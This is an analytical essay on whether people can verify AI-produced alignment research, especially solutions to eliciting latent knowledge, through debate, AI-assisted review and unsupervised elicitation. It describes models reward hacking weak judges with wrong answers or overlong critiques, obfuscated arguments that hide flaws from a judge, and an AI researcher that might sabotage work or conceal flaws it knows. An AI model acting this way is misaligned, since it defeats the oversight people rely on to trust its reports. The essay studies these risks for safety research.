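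For worst-case ELK, step 3 requires people to show that any method that passes the tests produces an honest reporter, however training shapes the system. If they could show that, they could search for a practical method that passes, and finding one would solve ELK. So proving that a set of tests is good enough may be about as hard as the original problem.

People can avoid the objection by letting AI systems supply the reasoning, or invent new kinds of experiment, and then checking these themselves. But they would again face the difficulty of checking conceptual arguments. Evidence produced by an AI system can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent told to find misbehaviour might keep rewording a harmless request until a mostly safe model does something harmful, and people would have to decide whether such a request would ever occur in practice. Worst-case ELK is easier in this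 one respect, because a far-fetched case counts as long as it could happen.

Automated experiments could still be useful. People might work out the safety argument once and then use it for hundreds of methods, which would save a lot of time. A good argument might also simplify the plan. If people had reason to believe that every unsafe model misbehaves in some situation that an AI system could find, they could train one model to search for such situations and another to behave well in them, without needing an agent to design the research.

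### Is a method that works on real systems enough?

People who favour experiments can reply that a developer needs a method that works on the particular system it deploys, not on every system that training might produce.

An ELK method does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can help even when it is no better than the sources people already have, as long as it makes different mistakes.

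Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that automated experiments can improve large commercial models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model improved a stronger one on the ten failures, as measured by an AI auditor.

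The reply defends the first premise of the bootstrapping argument well, since that premise requires only that early systems be honest enough to work with. It helps less with the worst-case problem, because it changes the claim that people have to check. It is easier to show that a method works on our system than to show that it works however training shapes the system. An AI doing the research could be asked to show the second and instead give excellent evidence for the first, and people could not tell the difference from the scores.

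Even the narrower claim needs an argument when nobody can check the answers to the important questions. Wen and colleagues had a test with known answers, so they could tell that their method hadn't transferred to Claude Sonnet 4. If an ELK method stopped working on questions that people can't answer, the reporter would keep giving plausible replies.

A developer could train a copy of her own system to have a quirk like Bob's, then test the method on that copy. The result would depend partly on how she trained it. Mallen and colleagues' best probe recovered 76% of the gap when they created the quirks by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and 69% when they retrained all the parameters. The result might be different again for a system that learned during its original training to tell people what they expect to hear.

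## Can AI assistance, or trust in the AI researcher, replace a human check?

If test scores can't show whether a method covers every case, somebody has to judge an argument that it does. People could do this with help from other AI systems, or they could rely on what they know about the system that wrote the argument. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. For example, to find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could study the book, or you could look into who the professors who wrote it are and how they work.

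Most people judge research partly by checking the argument and partly by trusting the researcher. When a colleague shows you an argument, you usually have good reason to think she is trying to get it right, so you check less of it. Carlsmith warns that it may be harder to get evidence that an AI system is trying to get its argument right, in which case people have to check the argument more carefully. Deliberate sabotage by the AI researcher would undermine both approaches, but each has serious problems even without it.

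### A debate about one claimed solution

Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, which means using AI help to extend what people can evaluate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can settle.

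*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for bugs. Their argument might end in a dispute about which version of a library the program runs on. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

In a debate about ELK, an AI critic would act as the breaker. For example, it could try to break the amended speed penalty, which penalizes the reporter for the computation the predictor had to do before the variables the reporter reads were available.

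1. The proposer claims that the penalty favours the direct translator for every predictor, because a human simulator always has to wait longer for its information.
2. The critic disputes "always", and describes a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out.
3. The proposer answers that the simulator still has to wait until the predictor has worked out what people will see.
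4. The critic replies that in this story the predictor has worked that out as soon as the thief tampers with the camera.
5. The judge decides one question: after the tampering, does what people see still depend on whether the thief steals?

It doesn't, so the critic wins. The judge didn't have to understand the rest of the proposal or invent the careful thief, which was the hard part for a checker working alone.

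Debate helps less when the critic loses. The critic's failure to find a counterexample is good evidence only if it would probably have found one had one existed. So a person still has to decide how good the critic is at finding counterexamples, even though she no longer has to search for them herself. If the critic and the proposer are copies of one model, they may also miss the same counterexamples.

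### When neither side can find the flaw

A flawed argument can survive a debate even if both debaters know it is flawed. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that 8,051 is prime by making three claims: no number from 2 to 30 divides it, none from 31 to 60 does, and none from 61 to 89 does. A critic with a calculator would soon find that the last claim is false, since 83 × 97 = 8,051.

But if the number is hundreds of digits long, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. So the critic can show that one of the claims is false but may not be able to tell which, and it loses if it challenges the wrong one. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose on its own in earlier experiments on debate.

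An ELK proposer could cause the same problem unintentionally. It might sort all possible predictors into a thousand kinds and claim that its strategy works for each. The critic might have good reason to doubt the overall claim, because every similar strategy has failed, but not know which of the thousand cases to attack.

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules to deal with this. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question for a person to answer. If the prover bet in the right direction, it earns more the further off the estimator was.

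Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while giving the whole argument a low chance. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is only 10 points off. If the prover uses the same strategy inside that subclaim, the next figure is about one point off. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

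Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive payoff in this protocol, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains low using not much more computation than the prover does.

"Suitable" stands for some strong assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every question that its argument breaks down into, and the human answers at the end count as the truth. The argument also has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from true to false or back, then the main conclusion may change with probability at most

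ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4, and it can survive quite a few of them turning out to be wrong.

A worst-case argument is much more fragile. Suppose it has q subclaims, one for each kind of predictor, and needs all of them to be true. If one subclaim chosen at random is made false, each subclaim has changed with probability 1/q, but the conclusion certainly fails, so ρ = q. This is the largest ρ possible for an argument with q subclaims.

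The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds. With ten subclaims and five rounds, that is one in a million for the fragile argument and one in 64 for an argument with ρ = 2. An honest prover can be distinguished from a dishonest one only if the estimator's errors are smaller than this payoff, and the paper's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the error. By that bound, the fragile argument would need about 240 million times as much computation as the argument with ρ = 2. The saving that makes the protocol attractive depends on ρ being much smaller than q.

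So the protocol may reject a correct solution to worst-case ELK. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of mistake and think people should distrust a long argument that depends delicately on many imprecise judgements. A proposer might avoid rejection by finding an argument for the same strategy that is less sensitive to those judgements, since the theorem requires only one such argument.

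The limit on a dishonest prover's gains also holds on average over many questions. A system trained this way could answer nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong about ELK, which is a single question and probably an unusual one.

The paper follows an earlier preprint that had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error. The researchers who wrote the preprint were experts on this subject, but their definition still didn't do what they needed.

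Most protocols treat a single person's answer to each final question as clear and correct, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it always will be. In alignment research, some of those questions will still be hard, and experts will disagree about them. In an ELK debate, the last question might be whether the critic's imaginary predictor is possible, or whether it "knows" where the diamond is. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that is true of alignment.

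### Do judges decide better with help?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment with human judges, and its results are fairly encouraging. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after the debate. For comparison, others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

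| How people decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Alone, after questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| By group vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| By group vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three improvements after debates are statistically significant. But guessing would be right half the time, and more than four in ten people who judged a debate alone still chose the false statement. The nine-point gap between the final scores of the debate group and the single-adviser group could also easily be chance, because the percentages appear to come from only 92 and 80 people, respectively.

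Confidence was some guide to accuracy. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made only 28% of the judgements. Group discussion after the debate made no difference.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges true or false beliefs about the topic and had them discuss their verdicts in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. If AI reviewers replace human ones, they should probably not all be copies of the same model.

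These debaters had no training in debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only a solution, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

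The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues say it also kept the critic from explaining itself properly. They think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. A critic can describe the careful thief in 150 words, but it might need more for a subtler counterexample or the repair of a strategy.

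One experiment used factual questions and the other used mathematical ones, all with known answers, so neither covered conceptual questions. Carro and colleagues also report that earlier experiments went better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and that without this advantage debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. People checking an ELK paper would have the same paper as the debaters, which is closer to the case without the advantage.

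Some recent work studies conceptual argument, but not whether AI help makes people better judges of it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 criticisms of arguments in subjects such as AI safety and decision theory. Experts rated each criticism for correctness, for how much it damaged the argument, and for several other qualities. Models that were more capable in general predicted the ratings better, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. This slightly weakens the hope that a critic will find more flaws if it thinks for longer.

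*The Counterexample Game* (2026) comes closest to ARC's method. Language models proposed definitions of philosophical concepts, looked for counterexamples, and repaired the definitions. Human philosophers produce better definitions when they do this over long periods, but the models' definitions got longer and less natural with repeated rounds and began to go in circles. A checker would have the same reason to worry about an ELK strategy that gains a new clause after every counterexample.

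People seem to like AI criticism, but they may not judge research better because of it. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to the human ones and surveyed the people involved. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, across 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The review system also caught more of the errors that the researchers had planted in published papers than an ordinary language model did. But the survey didn't measure whether people made more correct decisions after reading the AI reviews.

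AI developers may not yet rely on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Does ARC's counterexample rule out assisted checking?

ARC concluded in 2021 that AI assistance would not solve ELK, even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly. This might suggest that assisted checking would fail too.

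The obstacle was that gradient descent may learn some things with far fewer resources than AI-assisted science needs, in which case the vault's operator couldn't learn everything the predictor knows within the resources that a solution allows.

Christiano and colleagues also considered imitative generalisation, which uses gradient descent to find a model of the world that people can use. But the model that predicts best might not include the concepts of diamonds and robbers, and then people could still label only the footage.

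Both counterexamples are about producing training data at a competitive cost. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and a solution may add 5% to that (both figures are invented). The operator's education and all her labels can then cost no more than $50 million, and she has to catch up again with the next system. But a paper that claims to solve ELK needs checking only once, so people could spend $1 billion checking it and use the result for every later system.

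A checker can also follow an argument about all predictors without knowing what any of them knows, much as a mathematician can prove something about all whole numbers without listing them. The operator does need some of that knowledge, because labeling an attack on the transistors requires understanding transistors.

Christiano and colleagues draw a related distinction by imagining that aliens hand us the code of a simulation we live in. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code, but people who could watch it run might learn to read it in a few years. ARC's counterexample therefore doesn't show that a one-off check must fail.

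It could still cause trouble less directly. Gradient descent might give an AI researcher a good sense of which strategies fail without giving it any argument it could write down. The AI might then in some sense know that its own proposal is flawed. People with AI assistants might be unable to find the flaw with any resources available to them, so they would want the AI to tell them what it is.

### Burns's programme

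In 2022, Collin Burns argued for using empirical methods to elicit a model's latent knowledge. He saw his problem as similar to ELK but dropped the worst-case requirement. He worried that much theoretical alignment work was either ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work would not carry over to systems more capable than people. He proposed experimenting on current models with methods that use no human labels. These methods don't depend on people knowing the answers, so there is less reason to expect them to fail once the questions become too hard for people.

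Burns hoped to exploit regularities that trained networks happen to have, which a worst-case solution is not allowed to rely on. Networks often represent useful features in a simple way, and knowing whether a text is true should help predict how it continues. Truth also has a logical structure that few other features share, and contrast-consistent search was his first attempt to use that structure.

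He expected a very capable language model to have only a few features that behave like truth, such as "this is true" and "people would say this is true". Researchers could find them all and choose between them. If there were four, researchers could identify the right one from the answers to two yes-or-no questions, which is far less information than labels for thousands of hard questions.

Burns hoped to recover the model's own beliefs, including ones that no human shares, but he said his experiments hadn't shown this was possible. He set aside models that actively hide what they represent, and he guessed that the models of 2022 might represent only what people would say. If so, a method could do well on every test by finding human opinion, and nobody would know whether it could find anything else. An AI researcher at roughly human level might have its own beliefs about an ELK proposal, or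 it might mostly represent what reviewers would think of the proposal.

### Labels from the model itself

Burns later worked with colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere on a stronger method, the search for mutually consistent labels that failed on the poems about the sun. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, measure how well the labels predict each other with the score

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

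Here P is the probability the model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other labeled examples. A high total suggests that all the labels express one idea the model already has. Developers then train the model on its own labels.

This worked as well as training on the datasets' own labels, and better than training on labels from paid crowd workers, for school mathematics, common misconceptions and judgements of helpfulness. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another model rated this assistant above one they had trained with human supervision.

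So people may not have to supply labels for some fairly fuzzy tasks. But the concept "sounds like good alignment research" might be more prominent in the model than "has no counterexample", and labels based on it would be just as coherent. The method also needs many examples in the model's input at once, so it doesn't work with long ones, and an ELK proposal can run to dozens of pages.

Later tests have given worse results. On Canavan and colleagues' datasets, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions. When the task was to label whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the speaker's political side better than the facts.

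Even methods that were good at picking out correct mathematics were about as confident on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. The researchers say a model may also be unable to answer fuzzy conceptual research questions. An elicitation method might therefore report with confidence that an ELK strategy works when the model has no real view.

The tests used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first, and left out methods that retrain the model, including the full version of Anthropic's method. Newer systems might do much better. But Canavan and colleagues are mainly concerned that failures on questions nobody can answer would go unnoticed, and a more capable system doesn't remove that problem.

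The technique in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which asks a model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve, would require a similar extrapolation. The model could be trained only on judgements from reviewers who miss some flaws, though some miss fewer than others, and it would have to infer what a reviewer who misses none would approve.

### Asking the system about its own solution

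Suppose an AI researcher has written a worst-case solution and people ask it, "Do you know of a flaw in this?" That is itself an ELK question, so they would be using a method for eliciting knowledge to check the proposed one. A direct translator would report any flaw the system knows about, while a human simulator would report the flaws that reviewers would find. Both give the same answers on every proposal whose flaws the reviewers know, so training on those proposals doesn't separate them.

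This isn't necessarily circular, because the method the checkers use has to work only on one roughly human-level system that they can study at length, while the solution they are checking has to work on every system that training might produce. The bootstrapping argument depends on that difference. If the weaker method does make this system honest about this question, the system's answer is evidence about the solution.

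When an AI system describes a flaw in a proposal, the circularity of using AI to check this research does no harm, because people can check the counterexample without trusting the system. Even an unreliable system is worth asking, though false alarms waste some time. An untrusted report that a flaw exists can also help people choose which of a thousand proposals to read first.

The circularity matters when people treat a "no" from the system as a reason to accept the proposal. That answer is only as reliable as the empirical method behind it, which experimenters have validated on questions whose answers they could find out.

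An honest "no" may also be wrong, because the system may not know about the flaw. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 proposals are correct and that the system never reports a flaw in a correct one.

| Wrong proposals whose flaw the system knows | Known flaws it reports | Wrong proposals that get a "no" | Share of "no" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 198 | about 5% |
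| 99.9% | 100% | about 1 | about 91% |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 50 | about 17% |
| 99.9% | 50% | about 495 | about 2% |

In the first row, the system is perfectly honest, but its "no" is still usually wrong. In the second, it is honest and knows nearly everything, so people could reasonably rely on it a good deal. If it reported only 95% of the flaws it knows about, most of the reason to rely on it would be gone. Yet an elicitation method that was right 95% of the time would look like a great success on any of the testbeds described earlier.

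Making an AI researcher more honest can't make up for knowledge it lacks. A system that learned from the same refuted strategies as everyone else may sincerely but wrongly report that a new one works. People could ask a more capable system, which would recognize more of the flaws, but they would have less evidence about whether their method had made that system honest.

Trust in the AI researcher could still add to an ordinary check. If ten specialists and an AI critic have found no flaw in a proposal, and the AI that wrote it also reports none, that report is further evidence that the proposal is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the AI would have noticed and reported a flaw that the others missed.

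### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith proposes improving both kinds of evaluation before anyone has to rely on them for conceptual work. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can judge fairly well. They would then have many AI researchers work on methods for evaluating everything else.

Those researchers could run many experiments on debate and related protocols, including versions no person has thought of, since people can test a protocol once it has been proposed. They could study how models generalise from tasks people can check to those they can't. They could also do far more work on interpreting the internals of networks, which might show whether a system that calls a proposal sound is reasoning about the proposal or about its readers. People would wait for these methods to improve before using them to automate conceptual research.

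He wants AI systems only to match the best human experts, so he expects their research to be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build such systems without any major conceptual advance that they would have to judge by argument alone. If he is right, the plan can start without a solution to worst-case ELK.

Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments on evaluation are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where the truth is hard to establish. He also acknowledges that the experiments might show that even the best oversight methods are of limited use. He suggests that a huge team of untrained people probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, even if they split up the work and listened to AI systems debate it.

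Bowkis and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, are more doubtful about moving from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Developers would have to train a system on an easier task and hope that its skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design a better test. But that training teaches it how models behave in the existing tests, so if those tests don't measure honesty, the system has learned to predict the wrong thing. Nor can people measure how well the skill carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

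Bowkis and colleagues answer the objection that models already do well at fuzzy tasks such as writing by arguing that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on reliable feedback. They see two ways to justify trust in the harder cases: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or oversight good enough to judge the hard task directly. Carlsmith's automated researchers would work on both, so the disagreement is largely about whether that work can succeed while its results are still easy to check.

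For ELK, the easier task might be to find flaws in strategies that ARC has already refuted. But a current system was probably trained on ARC's refutations, so a good score could come from memory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people completed after a model's training data ends. An ELK version would use strategies that somebody refuted after that date. It would measure how often the system found the flaw, and how often it reported a flaw that its internals suggested it had found. A good result would justify more trust in the system when it reports no flaw, although the test would include only flaws that people had managed to find.
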